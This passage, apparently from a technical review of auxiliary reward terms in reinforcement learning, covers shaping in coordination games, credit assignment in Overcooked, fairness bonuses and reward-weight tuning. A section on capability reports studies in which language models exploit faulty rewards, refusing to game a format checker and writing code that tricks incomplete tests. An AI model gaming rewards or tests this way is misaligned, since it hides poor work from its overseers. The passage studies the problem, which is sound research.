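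The misleading potential is highest after a mismatch, but the teams that received it did not end up miscoordinating. The agents probably chose different actions in the coordination state at first and lost 10 points each time, so the first agent learned to avoid that state. They would then have rarely gone there and had little chance to discover that matching earns a reward. These teams settled on the safe choice after about 10,000 episodes, while teams without an added term took about 29,000 to settle.

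The misleading potential therefore reduced each team's score by 1 point per episode, the difference between the best equilibrium and the safe one. The bonuses that were not potential-based reduced it by 20. With these bonuses at λ = 1, each agent gets 20 points for a match and 30 for a mismatch, so either of two matched agents gains by switching. The bonuses also remove the safe equilibrium, since the first agent can now get at least 20 in the coordination state. The theorem no longer applies, and miscoordination becomes stable.

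A potential could do more damage in a game whose equilibria differ more in payoff, but the team may also find it easier to escape the worse equilibrium. If the safe state paid 1 point instead of 9, a team stuck there would earn 9 points less per episode than it could, but the coordination state would be the better choice once the agents matched more than 55% of the time.

*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* also tests another environment, where two agents have to stand by the same piece of food and pick it up together. A hand-written term rewarded each agent for getting closer to its own nearest food, using a discounted difference of distances, as a potential-based term does. An agent still received 0.056 on average for moves that took it towards its nearest food but took the team away from the food both could reach soonest. Teams with this term learned faster, but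 their final return, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.664, against 0.704 for teams trained on the task reward alone. With five runs each and standard deviations above 0.2, this gap could easily be chance, but there is no sign that faster learning led to a better final policy.

### When only one agent receives the term

Suppose that only one of the two agents in the coordination game receives the bonuses that are not potential-based, again at λ = 1. Devlin and Kudenko did not run this case, but its equilibrium follows from the payoffs. In the coordination state, the two agents now want opposite things:

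| Choices | Agent with the bonuses | Agent without |
|---|---|---|
| Same | 20 | 10 |
| Different | 30 | −10 |

Whichever actions the two agents choose, one of them would do better by switching. If either agent favoured one action, the other could exploit this, so the only equilibrium in this state is for both to choose between a and b at random with equal probability. They then match half the time, so the expected team reward is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10 = 0.

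The outcome of the whole game depends on which agent receives the bonuses. The first agent's opening move decides which state the pair enters. If the first agent receives the bonuses, it expects 25 points in the coordination state and 9 in the safe one, so it chooses the coordination state, and the team reward averages zero. If the second agent receives them, the first expects zero in the coordination state, so it takes the safe 9 points. The same term at the same weight therefore lowers the team's reward by 10 points in the first case and 1 in the second.

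Both results are better than the −10 the team gets when both agents receive the bonuses, because the agent without them still tries to match. Real learners may not find the exact equilibrium. They might instead keep switching actions, one to get a mismatch and the other to restore the match.

When every agent receives the same sum of rewards, their interests stay aligned, though possibly on the wrong goal. The team then behaves like a single agent with a mixed reward, and its best joint policy likewise changes at a switching weight. Giving agents different added terms can also create conflict within the team.

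One-sided terms can also help everyone. *Hybrid Human-Agent Social Dilemmas in Energy Markets* (Perera, de Nijs and Garcia, 2026) studies programs that schedule household appliances. Each household has its own costs, so the households do not share a reward. If two households both run an appliance at their preferred time, the higher electricity price costs each 1 unit. If one moves to another time, it has a combined electricity and inconvenience cost of 1.5, and the other has no cost. Taking turns would cut the average cost per round from 1 to 0.75, but a household that cares little about the future prefers not to move.

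Adding a bonus for taking turns left the pure equilibria (those without random choices) in place, including the one where nobody moves, but changed which one the households reached. In 1,000 simulations where future rounds counted for about half as much as the current one, most pairs without the bonus never moved, while pairs with it took turns. When only one side received the bonus, both sides had lower costs than with no bonus. The side without it gained more, because the bonus made the other side more likely to move first.

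### Who gets credit for an onion

Which agent receives an added reward can decide whether a team learns anything. In the Forced Coordination layout of Overcooked, a counter separates two cooks. One cook, the supplier, has the onions and must pass them to the other, who has the pots. The standard bonus for putting an onion in a pot goes only to the cook who puts it there, so the supplier gets nothing for passing it over.

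*Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* compares this arrangement with one in which the cooks split every bonus equally. Both versions reward the same events and give the team the same total points for each. With the split, teams earned 65.6 points per episode from deliveries, or just over three soups. When only the acting cook received the bonuses, teams earned 0.4. There were only five runs per version, but the return was lower in every run without the split.

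The study repeats the comparison with a reward that a language model wrote. This reward gave 4.5 points to the cook who placed an onion in the pot and 1.5 to the supplier. When the researchers gave all 6 points to the cook, useful placements fell from 13.8 to 2.1 per episode, and the return again fell to 0.4.

The supplier still receives half of the delivery reward in both versions, or 10 points per soup. Supplying onions therefore earns the supplier reward once the team delivers soups regularly, so good teamwork is probably still an equilibrium, but it is hard to reach. Until the first valid delivery, a supplier without a share of the onion bonus is in much the same position as an agent trained on the task reward alone, and teams trained that way also earned nothing.

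This also helps explain the one-onion soups described earlier, which came from teams where only the acting cook got the bonuses. A cook whose partner rarely passes an onion can still earn points by cooking whatever arrives. Penalties for invalid soups gave the supplier no reason to pass more onions. When the language model kept the penalties and added shared credit for useful onions, the return in a trial run rose from 0 to 110.7.

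The effect depends on the learning algorithm. Here, each agent learned from its own reward. Many algorithms for teams add up or average the rewards and train every agent on the result, so the designer's choice of recipient makes no difference. Such algorithms credit the supplier automatically, but they also credit a teammate who did nothing.

### Rewarding handoffs and rewarding influence

In a kitchen where cooks depend on each other, a designer might reward cooperation directly by giving points for each handoff. Sheng and Paleja tested such a bonus in two layouts with three agents, counting a handoff when one agent put an item down and another picked it up shortly afterwards. In Pipeline, the agents have to pass onions along a chain to get them to a pot. In Asymmetric Advantages, some agents are closer than others to the things they need.

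The experiment compared this bonus with an influence term and with no extra term, using the same learning algorithm and 12 random seeds for each. All three versions kept the usual bonuses for onions and soups. The table gives average scores and standard deviations.

| Layout | No extra term | Handoff bonus | Influence term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 105.1 ± 16.8 | 48.0 ± 47.7 | 155.5 ± 48.4 |
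| Asymmetric Advantages | 176.7 ± 26.9 | 107.7 ± 80.5 | 195.6 ± 23.5 |

These scores seem to include the usual bonuses as well as the extrinsic return. For example, the best runs in one two-agent layout scored 315, which is not a multiple of 20 but equals nine complete soups at 34 points each plus three onions. At 34 points per soup, teams with the handoff bonus in Pipeline made fewer than two soups per episode, compared with about three for teams with no extra term.

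Two agents can pass an onion back and forth and keep the points from each handoff, so the handoff bonus has the same flaw as the bicycle agent's bonus for riding towards the goal.

The standard deviations with the handoff bonus are almost as large as the averages. Sheng and Paleja think that some teams got stuck exchanging items while others largely ignored the bonus. The figures fit this explanation. If 46% of the teams in Pipeline scored 105, as if there were no handoff bonus, and the rest scored zero, the average would be 48 and the standard deviation about 52, close to the observed 47.7. For Asymmetric Advantages, the same calculation with 61% of teams unaffected gives a standard deviation of about 86, compared with the observed 80.5. Other distributions could produce the same numbers, so confirming the split would require the scores of individual runs.

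Despite this spread, the harm is unlikely to be due to chance. The drop is about 3.9 times its standard error in Pipeline and 2.8 times in Asymmetric Advantages. The gain from the influence term is 3.4 standard errors in Pipeline but only 1.8 in Asymmetric Advantages, so it is less certain there.

Sheng and Paleja do not report the size of the handoff bonus or results for other sizes, which is the main weakness of the comparison. A smaller bonus might have stayed below the switching weight and still encouraged the agents to pass onions, so the experiment shows only that one handoff bonus displaced the goal.

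The influence term, which rewards an agent for making a teammate more likely to follow up within a set number of steps, benefited from some tuning. Sheng and Paleja tried windows of one, four and seven steps on these same two layouts and kept four, which did best. In Pipeline, seven steps gave a score 32% lower than four, or about 106 points, no better than having no influence term.

### Why the influence term did better

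Sheng and Paleja's influence term compares two forecasts of the probability that a teammate will soon take whichever action would most change the arrangement of agents and objects. The first forecast uses only the current scene, while the second also uses what the agent has just done. If the first is 0.30 and the second is 0.36, the agent earns 0.06 for that teammate. If the agent's action makes the teammate's action less likely, the agent earns zero. The term averages these amounts over all teammates.

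Sheng and Paleja attribute the influence reward's better result to the range of behaviour it covers. A handoff bonus rewards one kind of event, whereas an agent can also earn the influence reward by helping a teammate put an ingredient in a pot or take on a different role. Their explanation is plausible, but two other differences may matter as much.

The influence term is small compared with the reward for a soup. At its chosen weight, it adds around 0.005 points at a typical step, or about 2 points over a 400-step episode. A complete soup is worth 34 points, so at this level the agents have little reason to give up a soup for more influence.

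A fixed routine also earns almost no influence reward. If an agent always does the same thing in a given situation, its action adds no information beyond the situation itself, so accurate forecasts made with and without the action agree and the reward disappears. Two agents that settled into swapping an onion would soon lose the influence reward for it, but they would still earn a handoff bonus in full.

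Kim, Byeon and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, provide evidence that this kind of subtraction is important. They trained teams for simulated battles against opponents with varying strategies. Each agent received the team reward plus a weighted term for changing parts of the situation that affect how the opponent responds, such as the agent's own position. The term subtracts the average change that the agent's current policy would have caused, so in any given state it averages zero over the agent's own choices. The agent therefore cannot accumulate extra reward by staying where every action causes a large change.

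| Version | Wins against opponents seen in training | Wins against new opponents |
|---|---|---|
| No added term | 53.7% | 19.7% |
| Full term | 76.0% | 56.5% |
| Without the subtraction | 29.2% | 17.0% |
| Influence on the opponent only | 67.6% | 40.2% |

Without the subtraction, using the term was worse than using no term against familiar opponents. The full version also gives more weight to changes that matter for the team's expected return, and this weighting has more effect as training goes on. Rewarding influence alone still helped, but less, probably because some ways of affecting an opponent do not help the team win.

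Teams trained with a well-designed influence term can still score lower than a simple script or teams trained without the term. In Pipeline, Sheng and Paleja report that agents with no extra term scored 68% less than a simple script that passes items along. That puts the script at about 330 points, more than twice the average with the influence term. In some easier kitchens, agents trained with copies of themselves and no influence term did better than those with the term. In the three-agent Cramped Room layout, they averaged 504 points, against 432 for teams with the term.

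### Fairness

Researchers have mostly tested terms for fairness and cooperation in games where each agent has its own reward.

In an early example, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) borrowed two reward terms from behavioural economics in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*. A guilt-like term lowers an agent's reward when it earns more than the others, and an envy-like term lowers it when the agent earns less.

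The two terms promote cooperation in different ways. The guilt-like term directly changes the behavior of the agents that have it, so a group needs enough of them. In a game where someone has to clear waste for everyone's benefit, groups of five agents with this term earned a high total return, with two agents doing most of the cleaning. The envy-like term can work with only a few such agents, because they punish those who exploit the group, which makes exploitation less rewarding for everyone else.

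Punishment can also lower the group's total reward. Suppose an envious agent earns 4 points while another earns 10, and the envious agent loses half a point for each point of the gap. Its mixed reward is 4 − 3 = 1. If it can give up 1 point to destroy 4 of the other's, its mixed reward rises to 3 − 1.5 = 1.5, while the group's total falls from 14 to 9. The group benefits only if the punished agent then behaves better for long enough to make up the loss.

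Part of the benefit in these experiments came from timing. The guilt-like penalty gave agents immediate feedback about harm that would otherwise have shown up in the game's own rewards only later. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalty, its benefit disappeared.

### Reputation

Anastassacos, García and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperation and Reputation Dynamics with Reinforcement Learning*, studied cooperation between agents that seldom meet the same partner twice. In each encounter, an agent can give up 1 point to give its partner 5. Every agent has a public label of 0 or 1. An agent's label becomes 1 when it helps a partner labelled 1 or refuses to help a partner labelled 0. This rule makes cooperation an equilibrium, but refusing everyone is also an equilibrium, and agents trained on the game's payoffs alone usually learned to refuse.

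The researchers then mixed in an "introspective" reward, the payoff the agent would get from meeting a copy of itself. At a moderate weight, this raised cooperation to as much as 75%. The paper gives the best weight as 0.8 in one place and 0.6 in another. At full weight, cooperation was only about 50%, which the researchers attribute to the term because it "completely drowns out the signal from the environment".

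The introspective reward depends on how the agent would treat a copy with its own label, not on what it has done to its actual partner. Two copies that help each other earn 4 points each and two that refuse earn nothing, so the reward favors helping a copy. But an agent trained with full weight on introspection gets little information about how to treat partners with the other label. That would leave many of its choices close to random, which fits the 50%.

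A better weight also could not make the agents agree on whom to help. Some learned to help partners labelled 1, and others learned to help partners labelled 0. Each convention works if everyone follows it, and the introspective reward does not favour one over the other. When the researchers combined this reward with a few agents that always followed the first convention, making up 5% of the population, cooperation reached at least 90%.

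More cooperation can reduce a team's payoff. *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment* (Orzan, Acar and colleagues, 2024) used a similar introspective reward, weighted 0.9 against 0.1 for the game's payoff (λ = 9). In the game, two agents have 4 coins each and can keep them or put them in a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by a factor f and splits it equally, so the pair loses coins by contributing when f is below 1. The agents see f only with a large random error.

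The cooperation rates below are from Orzan and colleagues, and the payoffs follow from the rules of the game.

| f | Cooperation without the term | Cooperation with the term | Average payoff without | Average payoff with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 9% | 31% | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| 1.0 | 12% | 36% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1.5 | 16% | 45% | 4.3 | 4.9 |
| 3.5 | 40% | 78% | 8.0 | 11.8 |

An agent that considers only its own payoff should contribute when f is above 2, because it gets back half of whatever its coins produce. When it plays against a copy of itself, it gains by contributing whenever f is above 1. The introspective reward therefore makes agents contribute at lower values of f, and errors in their observations of f make them contribute even when its true value is 0.5. At f = 0.5, the term lowers each agent's payoff by about 0.4 coins per round, while at f = 3.5 it raises it by 3.8. If these were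 the only two games, the f = 0.5 game would have to come up almost nine times as often as the f = 3.5 game before the term lowered the average payoff.

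## The case for terms that change the best policy

In the coin game, the introspective reward makes agents contribute in some games where they would do better to keep their coins, yet it can raise their average payoff across many games. A designer may therefore have reason to accept a term that changes the best policy. Between 2009 and 2011, Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis, Andrew Barto and Jonathan Sorg argued more generally that a learner that cannot reach the best policy may earn more extrinsic return by learning from a reward with a different best policy.

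### The argument

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) gave the first version of the argument for reward terms that change the best policy, and *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) extended it to the design of artificial agents. The argument starts from the limits of real learners, which have finite experience, can plan only so far ahead, and may not observe or remember everything that matters.

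The next premise is that the designer cares about the extrinsic return this particular learner achieves. The return an ideal learner would achieve from the same reward is irrelevant if nobody can build one.

If both premises hold, the designer should choose a reward by its results. For a learner A in an environment M, the optimal reward is

R* = argmax_R E[extrinsic return of A in M when A learns from R]

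where R ranges over some set of candidate rewards. If the extrinsic reward is one of the candidates, R* does at least as well by definition. But nothing in the formula requires the two rewards to have the same best policy.

This fits the definition of displacement, which also compares what learners achieve. A term that changes the best policy does not displace the goal if the learner does better at the goal with the term than without it.

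### A forager with no memory

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, tested the idea on a simulated bird that looks for worms. The bird lives in a nine-square grid divided into three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. When the bird eats the worm, a new one appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The bird sees a worm only when they are on the same square, and it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked. It learns a model of its surroundings and always takes the action that looks best according to that model.

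The extrinsic reward is 1 point per worm. The intrinsic term is 1 − 1/c, where c is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same situation. Repeating an action earns 0.5 after 2 steps and 0.95 after 20. The researchers searched for the best pair of weights and measured the average number of worms eaten over 200 lifetimes of 10,000 steps each.

| Reward | Weight on worms | Weight on intrinsic term | Worms eaten |
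|---|---|---|---|
| Extrinsic only | 1 | 0 | 1.09 |
| None (random moves) | 0 | 0 | 60.5 |
| Best found | 0.147 | 0.989 | 408.7 |

The best weights give λ = 0.989/0.147, or about 6.7. With the extrinsic reward alone, the bird did far worse than one moving at random. Its model predicts food wherever it has found food before, so without the intrinsic term to keep it moving, the bird gets stuck instead of searching the other corridors.

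A potential-based term would not have helped. The bird already computes the best policy for its model at every step, and a potential defined on its observations would leave that policy unchanged.

Singh and colleagues also point out that the effect of a potential-based term fades as the agent learns. In another experiment, an agent lives for 20,000 steps, and food appears in boxes only in the second half. The best reward they found encourages the agent to open boxes from the start, so it has already learned to open them when the food appears. With a potential-based term, the agent might have lost the habit by then.

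### The comparison with evolved drives

Singh and colleagues compare the designer to natural selection, with reproductive success as the extrinsic reward. Animals also find other things rewarding, including food, sex and play. In a 1950 paper, the psychologist Harry Harlow described monkeys that worked for hours on mechanical puzzles without outside reward.

Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, explain why evolution did not make people care only about offspring. Evolutionary history has established that food is good for survival, while each individual knows local facts such as where the food is. A built-in desire for food lets the individual use both kinds of information.

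The comparison also shows that the argument stops applying once an agent fully understands the world. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that such an agent would do strictly better if it cared only about its number of descendants. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, repeats their example of the fear of snakes, which protects people who cannot reliably tell snakes apart but persists even after they learn that a snake is harmless.

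Evolution also selects drives over many lifetimes. Singh and colleagues imitated this by trying 54,000 reward functions in the box experiment. A designer who writes one bonus by hand has much weaker evidence that it suits the learner.

### How well the premises hold

To test how the benefit depends on the learner's limits, Sorg and colleagues let the bird see the worm but restricted how many steps ahead it could plan. From the worst starting point, the bird has to plan eight steps ahead to reach the reward. At each planning depth, they searched for the best weights. No reward helped at depth zero, where the bird moves at random. At intermediate depths, the intrinsic term helped a lot, in some cases as much as planning two steps further. At depth eight and beyond, it gave no benefit. The researchers conjecture that, in general, added rewards help less as learners become less limited.

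Removing a limitation can also work better than compensating for it with an intrinsic term. In a longer test with hidden worms, the bird with the best weights ate 0.0745 worms per step. A bird that kept track of the corridors it had checked ate 0.1153, or 55% more, without any intrinsic term. The argument for adding an intrinsic term is strongest when the limitation is impossible or impractical to remove.

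The second premise doesn't specify how long the learner will run, and changing that lifetime can reverse the optimal reward. Sorg tested an agent that earns 0.04 points for eating a worm and 1 point for eating a fish. To catch a fish, it has to carry a worm across the grid as bait without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward for lifetimes from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. For lifetimes of about 12,000 to 25,000 steps, the best reward strongly encouraged eating worms and punished eating fish. The agent could have learned to fish, but it would not have had enough time left to make up for the worms it had missed. For lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more, the best reward encouraged fishing and punished eating worms.

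A designer who chose the reward that scores best over 25,000 steps and then let the agent run longer would lose points. At 0.04 points per step, an agent that only eats worms earns about 2,000 points in 50,000 steps. The fishing agent takes about 12,000 steps to learn and overtakes the worm-eater's total at around 26,000, which implies that it earns about 0.074 points per step once it can fish. By 50,000 steps it would have roughly 2,800 points.

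Even when a better reward function exists, the designer has to find it. In the 2009 paper, Singh and colleagues gave an agent points only for eating, but it could not eat while thirsty. They tried 3,240 reward functions and found that a penalty for thirst helped only within a narrow range and worked best at 0.04. Some reward functions made avoiding thirst so valuable that the agent did not eat often enough. The same kind of term could help the agent or displace its goal, depending on the weight.

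Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) acknowledge in *Strong Mitigation* that the earlier results ignored the computing time this search takes. A designer might do better to use that time for deeper planning. In their experiments, agents that spent part of their computing time learning a reward did better than agents that spent it all on the extrinsic reward.

### When the learner improves

An intrinsic term that suits a weak learner can become harmful when the learner gets better at maximising the mixed return. For example, at the foraging bird's best weights, one worm is worth only 0.147 points, while the intrinsic term can add almost 0.989 points at every step.

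A more capable bird that planned perfectly for this reward could take each of its five actions in each of the nine squares exactly once every 45 steps. It would earn at least 0.989 × (1 − 1/45), or about 0.967, points per step, even without any worms. This tour visits the end of each corridor once, so it brings at most three worms per 45 steps, or 0.067 per step.

An efficient forager eats about 0.115 worms per step, but it repeats at most 22 combinations of observation and action. Its average reward is therefore at most 0.989 × (1 − 1/22) + 0.147 × 0.115, or about 0.961. The perfect planner would prefer the tour, although the tour brings little more than half as many worms. The weights that raised the limited bird's total from 1 worm to 409 would make the perfect planner a worse forager than the extrinsic reward alone would.

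In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) provide early experimental evidence that capability can have this effect. They trained agents on nine faulty rewards in simulations of traffic, an epidemic and insulin treatment, and in the Atari game Riverraid. They varied the size of the agents' neural networks by two to four orders of magnitude. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of these it fell abruptly.

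In one traffic simulation, the true goal was to keep journeys short, but the agent's reward was the average speed of all cars. Small networks learned to merge a car from a side road into the traffic. Larger ones stopped the car before it merged. This let the many cars on the main road go faster, but the stopped car never finished its journey. A designer who had tested only small networks would have had little warning of this change.

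Four of the nine rewards were faulty because one part had the wrong weight, so they are the closest to a badly weighted intrinsic term. The true reward fell with network size in only one of these four, compared with four of the other five. But network size is only one measure of capability. One wrongly weighted reward in Riverraid caused no harm as networks grew, but with longer training the true reward rose at first and then fell. Another Riverraid reward was for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger networks trained on it flew better and scored more points in the game.

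Recent experiments with language models also give mixed results. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, trained models to answer questions about images or refuse unsafe ones. One reward checked only the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusals. A larger model, used as a judge, found that 42.6% of answers exploited this flaw when the trained model had 2 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network), and 18.3% when it had 32 billion. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter model's answers were worse than before this training in 54.9% of comparisons.

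The learning algorithm also mattered. A harsher test gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and subtracted 1 for anything else. With one algorithm, exploitation fell from 67.2% to 45.5% as the model grew from 2 to 8 billion parameters. With another, the share of harmless questions that the model handled worse than before rose from 79.5% to 86.1%.

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, found that longer training made exploitation worse. They trained models to write programs and scored them with incomplete tests that a program could trick. A 14-billion-parameter model's pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 and then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the incomplete tests rose to 0.86. Larger models also began to reason explicitly about the faulty reward and how to satisfy it.

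Whether greater capability helps or harms may depend on how difficult the exploit is. Any model can learn to refuse, but tricking the tests takes programming skill, such as knowing how to return an object that counts as equal to whatever answer the test expects. If this explanation is right, greater capability is most dangerous when the exploit is too hard for a weak learner to find. The two studies use different tasks and measures, so comparing them cannot test this explanation.

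Comparisons of finished models are less informative because developers trained them differently. *SpecBench* (2026) compares coding models' scores on tests they can see with their scores on hidden ones. Stronger models tend to have a smaller gap, but even the strongest have one. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that exploitation fell as capability rose among Anthropic's reasoning models, but OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 had higher rates on ambiguous problems. It also warns that exploitation may have moved to harder tasks instead of becoming less common.

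### Six bonuses on five maps

Villalobos-Arias and colleagues showed in MiniGrid how bonuses affect limited learners when the designer can also measure the extrinsic return without the bonuses. They compared seven variants: no bonus, three kinds of bonus, and the same three with GRM, which subtracts each bonus later to preserve the best policy. The bonuses rewarded rarely visited states, random action choices (the entropy bonus) and prediction errors (the curiosity bonus). The researchers ran each variant ten times on each of five maps.

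Bonuses seemed to prevent failures on three maps. In the smaller key-and-door maze, two of ten runs without a bonus failed, and the average reward was 0.78, compared with about 0.95 with the visit-count or curiosity bonus. Two runs without a bonus also failed on a map where the agent must open a red door and then a blue one, while all ten runs with either of these bonuses succeeded. In the larger key-and-door maze, only the visit-count bonus helped, and GRM raised its successful runs from four to six.

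The evidence is strongest for the larger maze. If the bonus made no difference, all four successes would fall in the visit-count group about 4% of the time. Under the same assumption, both failures on the two-door map would fall in the group without a bonus about 24% of the time.

On FourRooms, the four-room map described earlier, five of the six bonuses lowered average returns. On the two-door map, GRM reduced the visit-count bonus's successes from ten runs to seven but improved the entropy bonus's results. In the smaller key-and-door maze, GRM delayed learning.

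The researchers tuned the weights by hand for each map. The table gives each variant's policy divergence from the agent without a bonus, followed by the variant's weight in brackets. A divergence of 0 means the same distribution of positions, and 2 means no overlap. There are no divergence figures for the larger maze, where most agents never learned the task.

| Bonus | Small key-and-door | Empty room | FourRooms | Two doors | Large key-and-door |
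|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit count | 0.40 (1) | 0.42 (0.01) | 0.62 (1) | 0.50 (1) | (0.01) |
| Entropy | 0.43 (0.001) | 0.77 (0.00005) | 0.84 (0.00001) | 0.99 (0.000001) | (0.001) |
| Curiosity | 0.31 (0.1) | 0.27 (0.01) | 0.76 (0.05) | 0.77 (0.000001) | (0.05) |
| Visit count + GRM | 0.37 (1) | 0.79 (0.01) | 0.72 (0.05) | 0.61 (0.1) | (0.01) |
| Entropy + GRM | 0.48 (0.001) | 0.78 (0.00005) | 0.67 (0.00001) | 0.55 (0.000001) | (0.001) |
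| Curiosity + GRM | 0.49 (0.1) | 0.32 (0.01) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.63 (0.000001) | (0.05) |

GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in five of the twelve comparisons and moved it further away in seven. This does not contradict its guarantee, which applies to the best policy, not the policy an agent reaches in limited training.

The largest divergence, 0.99, occurred at the smallest weight. With six actions, the entropy bonus is at most ln 6, or about 1.8, per step. At a weight of 0.000001 and γ = 0.99, the discounted bonus totals less than 0.0002, compared with a reward of up to 1 for finishing the task. Unless the training program magnifies such small rewards, most of this divergence probably comes from ordinary variation between runs. The study doesn't report how much agents without a bonus differ from one another, so there is no baseline for judging the other figures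 either.

Divergence also does not show which behaviour is better. On the two-door map, the agents without a bonus took inefficient routes, and the researchers judged the agents with the curiosity bonus to be closer to ideal despite a divergence of 0.77.

The lower returns on FourRooms count as displacement if they are compared with those of an agent trained without a bonus. But a designer could nearly switch the bonus off by setting its weight to 0.000001, so well-tuned bonuses should have done about as well as no bonus. Either the tuning, which was not exhaustive, missed better weights, or some of the differences are due to chance. The study also didn't vary the size of the agents' networks, so it cannot show whether the bonuses that helped here would harm a stronger learner.

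## Ways of setting the weights

The tuned weights in the MiniGrid study ranged from one millionth to 1. A weight is hard to interpret on its own because the term's total contribution is the weight multiplied by the term's raw size and the number of steps.

### From weights to points

The table below gives totals over a 400-step episode for the terms that Sheng and Paleja add in Overcooked. Besides influence and variety, it includes a steering term, which replaces those two for the agent that will play with people. The steering term rewards the agent when the team's recent play comes to resemble that of higher-scoring practice teams.

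| Term | Weight | Typical raw size per step | Weighted total per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influence | 5 | 0.001 | 2 |
| Variety | 0.01 | 0.5 to 1.7 | 2 to 7 |
| Steering | 0.5 | 0.01 | 2 |

None of the three terms is worth a delivery, and a whole episode of influence is worth less than one onion in a pot.

Sheng and Paleja justify their weights with the same kind of estimate, made per step. They want each term to be large enough to guide teams that rarely deliver a soup, and small enough to stay secondary once deliveries are common. They report only one value for each weight, so their experiments do not show whether an influence weight of 1 or 20 would have been better than 5.

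An estimate based on typical sizes may also be wrong because training can change those sizes. If teams learned to raise their raw influence from 0.001 to 0.01 per step, the term would add 20 points per episode, as much as a delivery. With accurate forecasts, the largest possible average raw influence is 0.25 per step, for an agent that chooses at random between an action that guarantees a teammate's response and one that rules it out. This would add 0.25 × 5 × 400 = 500 points, or the equivalent of 25 deliveries. Cooks are unlikely to get near this figure, but confirming that requires measuring their influence during training.

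A bonus can also have a large effect when its average size is small. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) trained agents in a task with a penalty, where agents without a bonus never reached the goal in 20 million steps. Agents with one novelty bonus reached it within the first few thousand steps, even though the bonus was only 0.3 times the size of the penalty. This is likely because a bonus guides an agent by differing from one state to the next, and its average size does not measure those differences.

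### Sweeps

After using the magnitudes of the rewards to choose a starting weight, a designer usually runs a sweep. The designer picks several weights spaced by a constant factor, such as 0.01, 0.1 and 1, trains a few agents at each, and keeps the weight that leads to the highest extrinsic return. The designer cannot compare weights by mixed return, because a larger weight on a positive bonus raises it even if behaviour stays the same.

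The spacing between the weights tested in a sweep can determine whether it finds a good one. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* reports that the best weight tested was 0.03 and that both kinds of agent collapsed at 0.1. A sweep in powers of ten would have skipped 0.03. The study then used 0.03 for a second bonus and for its other environments without a new sweep, which keeps the comparison simple but leaves open whether that weight suits them.

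Other evidence suggests that weights transfer poorly between games. *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization* tested weights that made the random-network bonus smaller than, similar to or larger than the game reward in a selection of Atari games. A bonus similar in size to the game reward helped a lot in James Bond but hurt in Yars' Revenge, and no single weight helped consistently. How hard a game is to explore was also a poor guide to the best weight. James Bond is supposedly easy to explore, yet a high weight did better there than a low one.

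In *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022) tried nine weights from 0.01 to 100 in two small environments. One was a corridor they designed so that the agent has to stop exploring to score well. The agent earns 1 point when it first reaches a goal square and another for every ten steps it stays there. Agents learned nothing significant at the low and high ends of the range, and small changes in weight could decide whether they learned at all. How quickly the bonus fades with familiarity also mattered, which adds a second setting to tune.

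Testing nine weights with five runs each takes 45 training runs. Adding a second term with nine weights of its own and testing every combination brings the total to 405. Schäfer and colleagues object that papers often report only the runs at the best weight and leave out the runs needed to find it. They add that a sweep is a form of exploration. If only one of the nine weights leads the agent to the goal, part of the credit given to the bonus belongs to the search over weights.

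### Adapting the weights to the final score

A sweep keeps each weight fixed for a whole run, but an agent may need a bonus early in training and do better without it later. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the right balance may vary between tasks, stages of training and even states. An outer search can change the weights during training based on which agents do best at the real task.

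Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used such a search for simulated soccer with two players on each side. Their reward had four parts: scoring a goal, conceding one, moving towards the ball, and sending the ball towards the opponents' goal. Each of 32 agents had its own weights for these parts, and the search worked as follows:

1. Agents play matches in randomly chosen teams and learn from their own weighted rewards.
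2. Each match result updates the players' Elo ratings, which predict how likely one player is to beat another. The added rewards play no part in the rating.
3. From time to time, the program compares an agent with another one chosen at random. If the agent's predicted chance of winning is below 47%, it takes over the other's neural network.
4. It also copies each of the other agent's settings, including reward weights, with a probability of one half. The program then changes some settings by about 20%.

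The weight on moving towards the ball soon fell relative to the others. Players first raced to the ball, but as the weight fell they gradually chased it less and spread out. Liu and colleagues also tested passing by giving a player the ball with two opponents in front and a teammate on one side. Early in training, players made 0 or 31 passes in 100 trials, depending on the teammate's side. Late in training they made 76 or 56. The soccer robot that vibrated against the ball had a similar bonus, but nothing reduced the bonus when it stopped being useful.

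The search also set a separate discount factor for each part of the reward. Over time, it gave players a short horizon for movement towards the ball and an increasingly long one for goals. A designer can therefore limit the effect of a recurring bonus by shortening its horizon as well as by cutting its weight.

It is unclear how much the changing weights contributed. Liu and colleagues added components one at a time. They introduced the movement rewards after the search was in place and did not test those rewards with fixed weights. The search also copied whole networks and adjusted learning rates, either of which could have improved play.

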